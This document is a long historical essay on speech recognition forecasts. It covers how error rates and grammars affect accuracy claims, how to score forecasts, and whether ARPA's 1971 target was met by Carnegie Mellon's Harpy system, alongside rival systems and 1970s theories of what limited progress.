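# What Past Forecasts About Speech Recognition and Spoken Dialogue Teach About AI Prediction

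## What was forecast, and how can an old forecast be checked?

Speech recognition is the automatic conversion of spoken language into text. A spoken dialogue system also works out what the speaker wants over several turns and answers aloud, as when a telephone line asks a passenger for a destination, then a date, then a yes or no. Attempts at speech recognition are older than the computer. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), begins with Radio Rex, a celluloid toy dog of the 1920s. Sound energy near 500 hertz released a spring that moved the dog, and the vowel in "Rex" happens to supply that energy. By 1952, Bell Telephone Laboratories had a machine that recognised spoken digits. Since about 1970, researchers, government funders, companies and futurists have predicted when further advances would arrive, from dictation to telephones that translate.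 Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so the forecasts can be checked, but this is harder than it sounds, partly because "recognising speech" can mean an easy task or a very hard one.

### Why some speech is harder

Vocabulary size is the most obvious influence on how hard speech is to recognize. Jurafsky and Martin count telling yes from no and recognizing digits as long solved, while open-ended speech, with 60,000 words or more, is much harder. The manner of speaking matters about as much. People speak more slowly and clearly when they read aloud or talk to a machine than when they talk to each other. In figures Jurafsky and Martin collected from around 2023 and 2024, good systems got 1.4% of words wrong on clean audiobook recordings, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, 11% on calls between family members and 25.5% at dinner parties with distant microphones.

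Accuracy also depends on who is speaking. Lindgren's March 1965 review of the field, *Machine recognition of human language*, reported that the 1952 Bell machine got 97 to 99% of digits right for a speaker to whom its engineers had adjusted it, but 50 to 60% without the adjustment. Noise is still a problem for current systems. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, simulated how newly recorded sentences would sound across a furnished room and ran the results through speech recognisers. For the 15 leading systems, the average share of wrong words rose from 4.4% close to the microphone to 41.3% in a noisy room.

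The permitted grammar is less obvious but matters a great deal for the older forecasts. Designers of early systems often fixed in advance which words could follow which. Perplexity measures how much freedom that leaves, and is roughly the average number of words that could come next. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and Reddy, 1990) reports tests of one recogniser on one 997-word task under three grammars. With perplexity 997, where any word could follow any other, it got 71% of words right. At perplexity 60 it got 94%, and at 20 it got 96%. So "a thousand words at 95% accuracy" is much harder to achieve without a restrictive grammar, and a headline would leave out which grammar was used.

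### Counting errors

The usual yardstick is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the machine's transcript with a correct one, using as few edits as possible, and counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N words in the correct transcript,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a caller says "Show me flights from Boston to Denver on Tuesday", which is nine words. One system returns "Show flights from Boston to Denver on a Tuesday". It has dropped "me" and added "a", so its word error rate is 2/9, or 22%. Another returns "Show me flights from Austin to Denver on Tuesday", with one substitution and a rate of 1/9, or 11%. The second transcript scores better, but the caller would be shown flights from the wrong city. Because inserted words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

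A semantic error, the kind a caller would complain about, is an utterance to which the system gives the wrong response, even if it recognized every word. By that measure the first system made no error and the second made one. The result of checking a forecast therefore depends on which measure the forecaster had in mind. A tight grammar can keep semantic errors low while word errors stay high, because the system needs to recognize only enough words to pick among a few possible requests.

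An average word error rate can hide large differences between speaking conditions. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed dictated messages to eleven current systems. Zoom's system and one of OpenAI's had almost the same word error rate on speech in a quiet room, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered speech their rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, and nearly all of the difference came from words that Zoom's system left out. These recordings came from one reader and included only 16 whispered messages, but the researchers found a similar split when they repeated the whispering test on 107 other speakers. Four systems lost 7 to 31% of the words, and six lost under 2%.

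### Kinds of forecast

Past forecasts are of several kinds, which need to be judged differently. A funder target is a dated performance goal set by whoever pays for the work. The best-known in this field came from a study group for ARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, in the early 1970s. Moore, a British speech researcher, quotes its wording in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, a personal timeline of the field. The wording included 1,000 words, an artificial grammar and "less than 10% semantic error". A target is weak evidence of what anybody believed, because an agency may set it high to stretch its contractors. The agency's money also helps to achieve the result.

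Expert surveys come closer to showing what researchers believed. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) brings together surveys of attendees at ASRU, a leading speech recognition workshop, from 1997, 2003, 2009, 2015 and 2021. Respondents read a list of statements about the future and gave the year they expected each to come true, or answered "never".

Some forecasts are one person's public statement. In 1976 Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University predicted that it would be possible within ten years to build a system for connected speech, in which words run together, for $20,000. Huang, Baker and Reddy reviewed that prediction in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014). They conceded that it took longer, but added that systems ended up far cheaper than Reddy had supposed. They don't give the year it came true, and Reddy was judging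 his own forecast.

Some forecasts extrapolate a trend instead of relying on opinion. Moore's example uses what he calls the human equivalent noise ratio, which is the ratio of speech to background noise at which a human listener would recognise words only as accurately as the machine does. This ratio rises as the machine improves. Moore estimated that recognisers gain 0.7 decibels a year on a new task but only 0.2 decibels a year overall. A gap of 10 decibels would close in about 14 years at the faster rate and in 50 at the slower one. Researchers also tend to move on to harder material as the old tests get easier, as Huang and colleagues describe, so a curve drawn from any one test is weak evidence about speech recognition in general.

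Market forecasts are the most numerous, with dozens in Moore's timeline, and perhaps the hardest to use. In April 2003, for instance, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan expected the voice recognition market to grow from $107 million in 2002 to $1.24 billion in 2009. Firms disagree even about the market's current size. For 2015, Tractica valued worldwide licences for voice and speech recognition software at $49 million, while MarketsandMarkets put the speech recognition market at $3.73 billion. Presumably they were counting different things, so a fair check would need a later count by the same firm, using the same definition.

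### Deciding whether it came true

Resolving a forecast means deciding, by a stated test, whether and when it came true. Few old forecasts came with a test, so the person checking has to choose one, and that choice can affect the verdict more than the forecast itself does.

Even a forecast with a number in it, such as "machines will transcribe English with fewer than 5% word errors", can come true in 2017 or not until after March 2026, depending on which recordings are used to test it. According to Moore, Google announced in May 2017 that its error rate had fallen below 5%. But on the public ranking maintained by Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (*Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2025), the best average error rate across English test sets in March 2026 was 5.42%, and the listed Google system had 6.42%. That ranking averages over meetings, earnings calls and parliamentary speeches as well as audiobooks.

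Measured error rates also depend on the scoring rules. Srivastav and colleagues ignore punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um" when counting errors, and treat "zero" and "0" as the same word. When Mansoor and colleagues instead counted wrong capitals and punctuation marks as errors, the range of error rates across systems on quiet English rose from 3.9–13.6% to 8.8–22.8%.

Vague wording makes a forecast even harder to check. One of the ASRU statements is "Automatic airline reservation by voice over the telephone is the norm". That could mean that most airlines offer such a service, that most people who phone an airline use it, or that most tickets are sold through it. The first could come true ten years before the second, and the third might never come true, since passengers can book on the web instead.

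"Human-level" causes the same problem. Another ASRU statement is that recognition accuracy equals that of the average human transcriber. In August 2017 Xuedong Huang of Microsoft claimed that his company's system had reached parity with people. At the 2021 workshop, the researchers' median answer was 2030, though only 21 of them replied. The 13-year gap depends on which recordings are used, which people transcribe them and how carefully they work.

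### Scoring the forecaster

Once forecasts have dates of resolution, the simplest thing to look for is bias, a consistent lean in one direction. A forecaster whose predicted events happen four years late on average is four years too optimistic. But events that have not happened yet have no arrival date, and leaving them out of the average drops the worst misses, which makes an optimist look more accurate than he was.

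Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about half of the events given a 50% chance happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Here are three invented forecasters facing the same five events, of which three happened.

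| Forecaster | Chance given to the three that happened | Chance given to the two that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% each | 60% each | 0.24 |
| B | 90% each | 90% each | 0.33 |
| C | 80% each | 20% each | 0.04 |

A is perfectly calibrated, since it gave every event a 60% chance and three of the five happened. But it doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and it barely beats a constant forecast of 50%. B is overconfident and does worse than the constant forecast. C is slightly too cautious but by far the most useful. With only five events, luck could explain much of these results.

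Hardly any speech forecast before the 2020s can be scored in this way, because the forecasters gave dates without probabilities. Reddy did not say how sure he was, and the ASRU respondents each gave only a year. One can treat the spread of their answers as a rough group distribution. If the group was calibrated, about half the statements should come true by their median dates. But disagreement among respondents doesn't measure how uncertain each one was. They could all answer 2010 even if each saw only a 50% chance of the event happening by then.

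### What machines can do and what people use

The ASRU list also mixes two kinds of claim. The statement that it is "possible to hold a telephone conversation" with a machine for ten minutes without noticing that it is a machine is a capability forecast, about what a machine will be able to do. The airline statement is an adoption forecast, about what people will commonly use. Two other adoption forecasts are the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that by 2009 people would create most text by continuous speech recognition, and Bill Gates's February 2008 prediction that within five years people would do more internet searches by speech than by typing.

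A capability forecast can succeed while the matching adoption forecast fails. For the summer of 2016, Moore's timeline lists a Stanford study in which speech recognition beat typing and a survey in which only 3% of iPhone owners felt comfortable using Siri, Apple's voice assistant, in public. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore, Li and Liao, 2016) reported that members of the public were more optimistic about the technology than experts were, and that most users still preferred typing. Users gave accuracy, privacy and online accessibility as their reasons, and a lower word error rate addresses only the first. A missed adoption date is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster misjudged the technology.

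### The forecasts people remember

The last difficulty is that only some forecasts survive to be checked. Moore describes his timeline as including "infamous quotations and notable predictions", so it is a poor sample of past forecasts. A hit rate calculated from it would mostly reflect which forecasts people find worth repeating.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced famous early predictions about AI back to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky had said a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away,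 but Minsky denied ever saying so. In a much less famous 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected adult-level machine intelligence to take more than fifty years. Muehlhauser still judges 1956 to 1973 to have been the peak of AI hype, but thinks the hype was less extreme than the best-known quotations suggest.

Lindgren wrote in 1965 that no machine could deal with continuous speech and that none was likely to before the end of the decade. This cautious forecast held up well. Huang and colleagues name Hearsay-I, a product of the ARPA work of the 1970s, as one of the first systems that could handle continuous speech. The forecast has since been forgotten, and Moore's timeline has no entry for 1965.

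Forecasters sometimes withheld their own cautious forecasts. Moore and Marxer recall that the answers to the first ASRU survey, in 1997, were "surprisingly negative". The attendees considered how funding agencies might interpret the results and agreed to keep them out of the open literature, where they first appeared in 2005.

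## Did ARPA's five-year forecast of 1971 come true?

The ARPA target came out of a dispute over whether to fund speech recognition research at all. In October 1969 John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Funders had reason to listen to him because he had chaired ALPAC, a committee whose 1966 report all but ended US government funding for machine translation.

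### Pierce's letter

Pierce wrote in the letter that speech recognition drew money in much the same way as "schemes for turning water into gasoline", and that most people working on it behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". KubeDojo's web history *The DARPA SUR Program* quotes both remarks.

*Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui 古井, 2015), a Japanese retrospective that borrows Pierce's title, summarises his technical argument. People hear very little of what someone else says and fill in the rest from what they already know. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, because the native speaker guesses better. A machine that recognised speech in general would therefore need roughly a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. Pierce also complained that the field had produced no solid knowledge, because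 its members were collecting experiences instead of doing experiments.

Pierce's letter contains two forecasts, neither with a date or a probability. He expected that general-purpose recognition would not arrive for some time and that special-purpose recognition would do very little. He also expected performance to stay very limited unless the machine understood speech with "something of the facility of a native speaker".

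Pierce's forecast about general-purpose recognition held up for many years. His conditional forecast, that recognisers would stay "very limited" unless they understood English much as a native speaker does, did worse. Huang and colleagues report that by the late 1990s dictation programs had vocabularies so large that users could not tell which rare words were missing. Most recognisers still used n-gram models, which predict the next word from the few words before it, and hardly anyone would call that a native speaker's grasp of English. Pierce could reply that these programs were still "very limited", since he never defined the phrase.

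According to Furui, the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research for several years, until Itakura, a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it. The letter also meant that researchers who wanted government money now had to say in advance what they would achieve.

### Bargaining over the target

ARPA's computing office took up the subject anyway. Bill Woods of Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Massachusetts, told the story at a government workshop on 13 November 1975, recorded in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). He credited Lawrence Roberts, who had run the office, with the original hunch that speech would be an enormous improvement on typing. ARPA brought together experts in computing, linguistics, speech engineering and phonetics and asked whether they could build, within three years,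 a system with a ten-thousand-word vocabulary that would cope with noise and any number of speakers and answer in real time.

The experts talked for a couple of days and said no. They said that if ARPA allowed five years and set reasonable objectives, there was "a good chance" they could succeed, and the project was well worth the risk. They cut the vocabulary to a thousand words, ruled out telephone speech, and reserved the right to restrict speakers to an artificial set of sentences.

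A study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University put the forecast in writing in May 1971. KubeDojo quotes the report as concluding that three years was not enough for the initial specification, but that five years gave "a reasonable chance of success" with the reduced one. The last line of the reduced specification gave the chance of a demonstration in 1976 as "moderate". The chance was thus described as good, reasonable or moderate in different passages, and nobody gave a number.

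The initial specification called for a system that could handle 10,000 words over a telephone line by 1973. Rejecting it implied a forecast that this could not be done in time, and that forecast was sound. In 1976 the best system ARPA had funded handled about 1,000 words, through a good microphone.

The forecasters were not neutral. Besides Newell, the study group included Woods, Reddy and James Forgie of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. BBN, Carnegie Mellon and Lincoln Laboratory all later received ARPA contracts to build systems. Members of the group therefore knew better than most people what their laboratories could do, but they also had reasons to promise enough to win the money and little enough to be safe. It's hard to say which way these incentives biased the forecast overall, but it was a negotiated goal and shouldn't be read as an outsider's prediction.

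### The specification and Harpy

The programme cost $15 million over five years, according to Wayne Lea's *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*. Lea worked at the Speech Communications Research Laboratory, which had been one of the programme's supporting contractors before ARPA and the armed services hired it in 1977 to review the programme.

One system, Harpy, met the goals. Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy developed it at Carnegie Mellon and demonstrated it on 8 September 1976. It answered spoken requests for documents. Harpy's results below come from KubeDojo and from Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, a paper for a December 1977 workshop. KubeDojo is also the source for the study group's goals.

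| Item | Goal set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Manner of speaking | Continuous speech | Continuous speech |
| Speakers | Many cooperative speakers of General American | Five: three men and two women |
| Room | Quiet | Computer terminal room |
| Microphone | Good quality | Close-talking |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 sentences from each |
| Adjustment by the speaker | Natural adaptation only | No result in Reddy's comparison |
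| Vocabulary | 1,000 words, slightly selected | 1,011 words |
| Grammar | Highly artificial | On average 33 words could come next |
| Task | Such as data management or computer status | Document retrieval |
| Model of the user | Simple psychological model | No result in Reddy's comparison |
| Interaction | Graceful | No result in Reddy's comparison |
| Semantic error | Under 10% | 5% |
| Speed | A few times real time on a machine doing 100 million instructions a second | About 28 million instructions per second of speech |
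| Date | 1976, with a moderate chance of success | September 1976 |

Harpy clearly met most of the targets in the table. Its error rate was half the permitted maximum, its vocabulary was slightly larger than required, and it recognized 97% of individual words correctly.

Harpy met the target in the speed row, but a user would still have found it slow. The study group had allowed "a few times real time" on a computer much faster than the one at Carnegie Mellon, which ran only about 0.35 million instructions a second. On that machine Harpy took 80 times as long as the speech itself, so a 2.6-second request would have taken about three and a half minutes. That works out to 28 million instructions per second of speech, and Reddy calculated the study group's allowance as about 300 million. By that reckoning Harpy needed only about a tenth of the computing it was allowed. I think Reddy's reading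 is fair, since the study group had written its goal for a machine that the contractors didn't have. But users would still have needed cheaper computers to get answers quickly.

Reddy's comparison gives no results for a model of the user or graceful interaction, the parts of the specification that concern conversation. The evidence that Harpy met the specification is therefore about recognising single requests.

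### The systems that missed

Carnegie Mellon had a second system, Hearsay-II, and published figures for its semantic error differ. Reddy's 1977 paper gives about 16% with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a more complex one, measured on about 100 sentences from the system's training data. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reports 9%, which would be within the target.

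That 9% represents two errors in 23 sentences, all from one speaker and new to the system. With a third error, the rate would have been 13% and the system would have failed the test. With so few sentences, the result is compatible with a true error rate between about 1% and 28%. Erman and colleagues wrote only that Hearsay-II came close to meeting the goals, which seems right.

According to their paper, a sentence counted as understood if the system produced the same database query that a perfect transcript would have. Hearsay-II got at least one word wrong in 19% of sentences, but about half of those still produced the right query. A goal of word-for-word accuracy would have been much harder to meet.

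Two other systems lasted until the end of the programme. BBN built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), which dealt with travel planning, and System Development Corporation (SDC) built the other with Stanford Research Institute. Dennis Klatt, an MIT speech scientist who had sat on the study group, published a review of the programme in 1977. He credited Harpy with meeting the goals and reported that BBN's system understood 44% of sentences and SDC's 24%.

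These figures make BBN and SDC look worse than they were, because their grammars allowed several times as many words at each point as Harpy's did. Lea thought that both groups had more ambitious goals, such as handling a sizeable subset of spoken English, and so ran out of time to test their systems and constrain them enough to reach 90%. The Stanford group put particular effort into discourse, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Erman and colleagues note that the group's own system never became fully operational on a large vocabulary.

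### "On time and within budget"

In his 1977 paper, Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI research where a five-year prediction came true "on time and within budget". He had helped write the target, and his group had built the only system to meet it, so he was once again judging his own work.

Reddy was right about the date, though it was close. According to KubeDojo, Harpy was ready for the document task on 13 August 1976, less than four weeks before the demonstration. Erman and colleagues say they also assembled the final version of Hearsay-II that August. With a delay of a few months, which is common in software, this famous success would have narrowly missed its deadline. The budget is harder to check because Reddy doesn't say what it was.

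Whether the prediction came true depends on how much weight one gives the conditions. Klatt judged Harpy favourably, but a reader who concludes from his verdict that it handled "a thousand words of continuous speech at 5% error" would be badly misled in three respects.

Harpy's accuracy depended heavily on its grammar. It compared each request with a network of every sentence the grammar allowed and returned the best match, so a request phrased in a way the designers had not foreseen could not be transcribed correctly, however clearly it was spoken. Reddy estimated that the grammar allowed 33 possible next words. Erman and colleagues got 10 when they averaged over the whole grammar and 40 when they averaged over their test sentences. All of these are small fractions of the 1,011-word vocabulary. When Reddy's group gave another system, Hearsay-II, a more complex grammar with the same vocabulary,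 the share of sentences with any error rose from 16% to 42%.

Calling five people "many speakers" is also generous, and each of them had to record 20 to 30 sentences before Harpy could recognise their speech. KubeDojo notes that later accounts differ on whether this adjustment was slight or substantial. Reddy mentions a test without it on 20 speakers, ten of them new to the system. The error rate was 7%, and as high as 11% over the telephone. But he gives these figures directly after reporting a 2% error rate for strings of spoken digits, and he still seems to be talking about digits. If so, they don't show how well Harpy would have recognised a thousand-word vocabulary spoken by someone new.

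The conditions were also unusually easy. Harpy's speakers were cooperative and sat in a terminal room with a microphone close to their mouths. Lea's list of what was still unknown in 1977 covered most of the differences between a demonstration and a product: how the systems would perform with more flexible language, more speakers, other dialects, noise, less training for each speaker, moderate-sized computers and real military tasks.

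None of this makes Reddy's claim false. The study group had written nearly all of these restrictions into the specification five years earlier, and the 1971 target was clearer than most forecasts in this field. But I object to the word "prediction". The study group estimated a moderate chance of success, and a single success can't show whether "moderate" was well calibrated. The failure of every system would have been just as consistent with the forecast.

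ARPA also had several chances of success, because it began with five groups building systems: BBN, Carnegie Mellon, Lincoln Laboratory, SDC and Stanford Research Institute. If each had a one in five chance of meeting the target, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The real chances were surely not equal or independent, since the groups shared data and ideas. But a funder can reasonably expect a target to be met even when each contractor will probably miss it.

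### Why the programme ended

ARPA's funding for speech recognition was in doubt ten months before Harpy's demonstration, so the dates don't support the idea that ARPA stopped paying because it found Harpy too limited. Major David Carlstrom, who managed the programme, opened the workshop of November 1975 by saying that funding was "reaching a very strained point". He said the programme was due to end in another year and was deeply concerned about what would happen then. ARPA wanted to keep the technology moving, he said, but would probably find it hard to fund the work at the same level. In Science Applications, Inc.'s minutes, he also says that speech recognition had reached a milestone and that things could now be demonstrated that had not been realistic before.

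ARPA could still have changed its mind after September 1976 but did not. KubeDojo found no single document or decision that explains why, so any account of the motive is partly guesswork. The programme had a fixed term, the budget was tight, and the researchers had delivered what they promised. Meeting the target left nothing obviously unfinished, which may have made the programme easier to end. Active development of Hearsay-II stopped at the end of 1976. Lea's group then visited the laboratories and asked what they would do with one more year, or with five, which suggests nobody had settled on a next target while the programme was still running.

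Later histories describe what came next as a collapse, and KubeDojo writes of a funding winter in US speech recognition research from 1975 to 1986. But the 1977 workshop proceedings *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (Breaux, Curran and Huff) give a more mixed picture. In his opening remarks, Curran, a Navy commander, said that total government and industry funding was rising despite the end of the ARPA programme, and that more than a dozen government agencies were supporting voice work. He also noticed money moving from basic research to engineering. Curran was promoting the field to possible sponsors, so I would discount his optimism somewhat. The two accounts could both be right if funding for long-range research on continuous speech dried up while funding for putting simpler recognisers to use kept growing.

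Those simpler recognisers show what buyers wanted. At the 1975 workshop, the Army presented a word recognition system for its tactical data equipment, and a speaker from the Federal Aviation Administration discussed recognising isolated words from a small vocabulary. Two years later, according to Curran, a growing number of companies were packaging recognition units for very specific markets. Users of these devices had to pause between words and keep to a short list of words.

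Harpy would have made a poor product by comparison. Each sentence cost about five dollars to process. Preparing its network for the document task took 13 hours on a large computer, and Erman and colleagues warned that the network and the computing needed to prepare it would grow very large with a more complex language. A customer with a different task would have needed a new grammar and another long computer run. But the goal in the study group's report was only a research prototype that people could use extensively for exploration and testing.

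### What the target could predict

A precise target encourages contractors to build exactly what it specifies. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy did so and met the target, while BBN and SDC spent effort on a broader range of English and missed it. Lea adds that groups rushing to finish "operational but restricted" systems left out some of the programme's scientific results. Restricting a system this way is reasonable, but it makes meeting the target a biased sign of general progress, because the system that succeeds is the one whose builders gave up the most generality.

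The target was also less useful for comparing methods than it looks. The 1971 report had called for public data so that outsiders could relate one system's results to another's, and KubeDojo regards this as the programme's lasting legacy. But BBN's system planned travel while Carnegie Mellon's retrieved documents, and their grammars differed greatly in difficulty, so the 1976 results were not the fair contest that KubeDojo takes them for. Lea, writing a year after the demonstrations, wanted future systems to be tested on a common task, or at least compared by a measure that could decide whether 50% on a hard task is better than 95% on an easy one. The 1976 results showed that Harpy had met the goals, but they were much weaker evidence that its approach was better than BBN's.

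Harpy's success did not make the next forecast any easier. In 1977 Reddy conceded that Harpy's design did not extend easily to vocabularies of over 10,000 words, but he expected a version that kept its network on disk to overcome this limitation. His forecast of a $20,000 system, made in 1976, the year of Harpy's demonstration, proved too optimistic about the date. For the 1971 target he had a list of permitted restrictions, four rival teams working on the same problem and $15 million from ARPA. The 1976 forecast had a price and a deadline but no agreed vocabulary, grammar or error rate, and the programme that might have paid for the system was about to end.

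## What did researchers of the 1970s and 1980s think was holding speech recognition back?

ARPA's 1971 target rested on a theory of why earlier recognisers had failed. Such theories matter to forecasting because someone who is wrong about what most limits progress will look for signs of progress in the wrong place. Newell's study group thought that the sound of a sentence did not contain enough information to identify the words, so a machine would also need knowledge of the vocabulary, the grammar and what a person doing a particular task was likely to mean. Huang and colleagues count six levels of knowledge in the group's report, from acoustic to semantic. They recall that people in the early 1970s thought using the higher levels might take major breakthroughs in artificial intelligence.

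The call for linguistic knowledge was older than the programme, and Lea traces it back to 1957. It also suited a change within AI. Erman and colleagues describe how researchers had started with general problem-solving methods and were coming to believe that powerful programs need a great deal of knowledge about their subject.

### Reading speech by eye

Some of the evidence came from people who tried to recognize speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of speech with time running from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and darker marks where there is more energy. At the 1975 workshop, Woods described experiments in which people wrote down the sounds they saw in spectrograms, without help from grammar or meaning. According to the minutes by Science Applications, Inc., he put their error rate at about 25%, even though they could list several possible sounds when unsure. In further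 experiments, they could also search a vocabulary for words that fitted their partial descriptions and judge which words made sense together. They then identified 96% of the words, and nearly all the remaining errors were confusions between "a" and "the".

These figures match an experiment by two MIT researchers, Klatt and Stevens (1973), reported in *On the automatic recognition of continuous speech*. They tried to read 19 sentences from five speakers. They left out 10% of the sounds, got 17% wrong, described 40% only in part, and got about a third fully right. They then used a computer to search a 200-word vocabulary. Most of the lists it returned did not contain the right word, but after long sessions with it, each researcher had identified 96% of the words.

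Woods took the result as a good sign for the ARPA programme. He also had a reason to blame the signal rather than the readers. Listeners find a single word cut from the middle of a recorded sentence much harder to understand than the same word spoken by itself. They do better when the excerpt contains two or three consecutive words.

The experiments showed that context helps, but not which kind of context. The spectrogram readers used vocabulary, grammar and meaning all at once, and their vocabulary was a fifth the size of ARPA's. If the short word list explains most of their success, a machine might need little more than a word list. The splicing result is ambiguous too. People's mouths move from each sound towards the next, so a listener who hears three words instead of one has more acoustic evidence as well as more grammar. The readers may also have been limited by their skill. According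 to *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading*, a later MIT thesis, early attempts such as Klatt and Stevens's had limited success, and interest in the method revived afterwards.

ARPA's contractors built the theory into their systems anyway. BBN's *Speech Understanding Research*, a 1974 collection of papers, describes a plan to use higher-level linguistic knowledge to make up for uncertainty about the sounds. Walker (1976), in *Speech Understanding Through Syntactic and Semantic Analysis*, described the Stanford Research Institute group's approach as distinctive for how much it relied on syntax and meaning to guide the analysis of the sound.

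### Four systems at Carnegie Mellon

Reddy describes four of the systems Carnegie Mellon built to combine these kinds of knowledge in different ways. Hearsay-I, which his group demonstrated in June 1972, had separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning. Each could propose words and check the others' proposals. In voice chess, for example, the meaning module used the position on the board to reject moves that made no sense. Hearsay-I got 69% of sentences wrong over a wide range of tasks, but only 21% on chess, for which the group had trained it carefully.

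Hearsay-II took the idea of separate modules much further. It consisted of many independent programs, called knowledge sources, each for a single kind of problem, such as grouping sounds into syllables or predicting the next word from the grammar. The programs read and wrote guesses on a shared data structure, the blackboard, rather than calling one another. The blackboard had levels for sounds, syllables, words and phrases. A scheduler chose which program to run next based on which guesses looked most promising.

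Erman and colleagues follow one request, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman", through the system. Hearsay-II first identified a set of likely words from the sound, then picked out short word sequences that seemed reliable and tried to extend them in both directions. Late in the search, it was still considering sentences that began "Are you". It checked three possible next words against the sound, rejected "usually", and kept "regularly" and "always" as weak matches. The search stopped with the correct sentence when no competing word sequence was worth extending. Another program then turned the sentence into a command to narrow a list of documents to those by Feigenbaum and Feldman.

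James Baker's Dragon, which Carnegie Mellon first demonstrated in April 1974, handled grammar and sound in one network instead of separate programs. Every path through the network was a permitted pronunciation of a permitted sentence, and each link had a probability. Dragon went through the recording from left to right, following all the paths in parallel and keeping the best route to each point, so it was certain to find the best-scoring sentence in the network. It got 51% of sentences wrong over a wide variety of tasks, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but ran roughly 5 to 10 times slower.

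In his doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Lowerre (1976) compared Hearsay-I and Dragon to find which of their design choices mattered. He based Harpy on that analysis, keeping Dragon's single network but dropping its transition probabilities, and he reduced computation by searching only a few of the best paths.

Lowerre illustrated the method with a toy grammar. It allows "please help" followed by "me" or "us", and "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something", which makes six sentences. A program compiled such a grammar into a network of words, replaced each word with a network of its pronunciations, and adjusted the pronunciations where words meet. Harpy then compared a recording with the network one segment of sound at a time. After "please", it kept paths through both "help" and "show". If the next segment fitted "show" much better, the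 score of the "help" path fell too far below the best score and Harpy dropped it. With this method, called beam search, more paths survive where the sound is unclear. For the 1,011-word task the network had 15,000 nodes, and Harpy typically had to compare only about 3% of them with the sound.

### Why the simpler design won

Harpy and Hearsay-II used the same programs to divide recordings into labeled segments, and Erman and colleagues report that the group tested both on the same data. This comparison is therefore much fairer than the one between Carnegie Mellon and BBN. Harpy made fewer errors and ran 2 to 20 times faster.

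Speed probably caused much of the difference in accuracy between Harpy and Hearsay-II. Harpy was fast enough to keep considering a path through several badly matching sounds. Hearsay-II had to commit earlier, and its early guesses were poor. The stage that proposed words from the sound found only about 75% of the words spoken, and on average about four wrong words scored higher than each correct one. In one test, the scheduler cut the share of sentences with any error to 29%, from 48% when every program ran in no particular order. But the system did worse when it also chose the order of work at the lower levels, because the scores on individual sounds and words were too unreliable to guide the search.

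Some of Harpy's advantage over Hearsay-II had little to do with its design. Erman and colleagues call Harpy's better rules for the joins between words an accident of history, since Hearsay-II could have used them. Harpy also got far more debugging, because it took little computation to run and Lowerre and Reddy settled its structure earlier, while Hearsay-II went through a massive modification very late in the programme.

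In their 1980 paper, Erman and colleagues still doubted that Harpy was the way forward. They thought it excellent for a highly constrained language, but expected trouble with tasks whose complicated knowledge would not fit into a single network. So the 1971 theory persisted even though the system that won the contest did almost no separate reasoning about language.

### Back to the sound

Lea and June Shoup, the director of his laboratory, ran the 1977 review of the programme. Lea reported that every group they consulted wanted better acoustic-phonetic analysis, the conversion of the signal into sounds. He wrote that ARPA's work on AI and language had gone so well that "the bottleneck is again back" in dividing the signal into segments and labelling them. He found this striking after decades of excellent work on phonetics.

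The people who had built the systems all agreed, which is fairly strong evidence, and the weak word guesses in Hearsay-II support their view. But Lea's laboratory specialised in phonetics, and he expected it to contribute to the work he was recommending. He also argued that systems should use prosody (the stress, rhythm and melody of speech), which he researched himself. One of his programs had found about 90% of the major phrase boundaries in connected speech from the rise and fall of the voice alone.

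A wider survey could have corrected for such interests. Lea and Shoup sent a questionnaire to about 100 researchers and technologists, asking about the ARPA project, the state of the technology and the work still needed. Lea's paper for the December 1977 workshop describes the questionnaire but reports no answers, and their final report was due the following August. Lea's finding about the bottleneck therefore reflects the views of the contractors he and Shoup had interviewed, not those of the wider field.

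At the same workshop, Reddy instead blamed slow progress on the number of design choices. A designer faced 10 to 15 decisions, each with 3 to 10 workable options, which Reddy estimated allowed between a million and a hundred million possible systems. Because the choices interacted, nobody could judge one without building a whole system around it. On this view, the remedy was to build many systems quickly and throw most of them away. Yet Reddy also wrote that even Hearsay-I's organisation would have been good enough to meet ARPA's target with the phonetic knowledge of 1977, which fits Lea's account better than his own.

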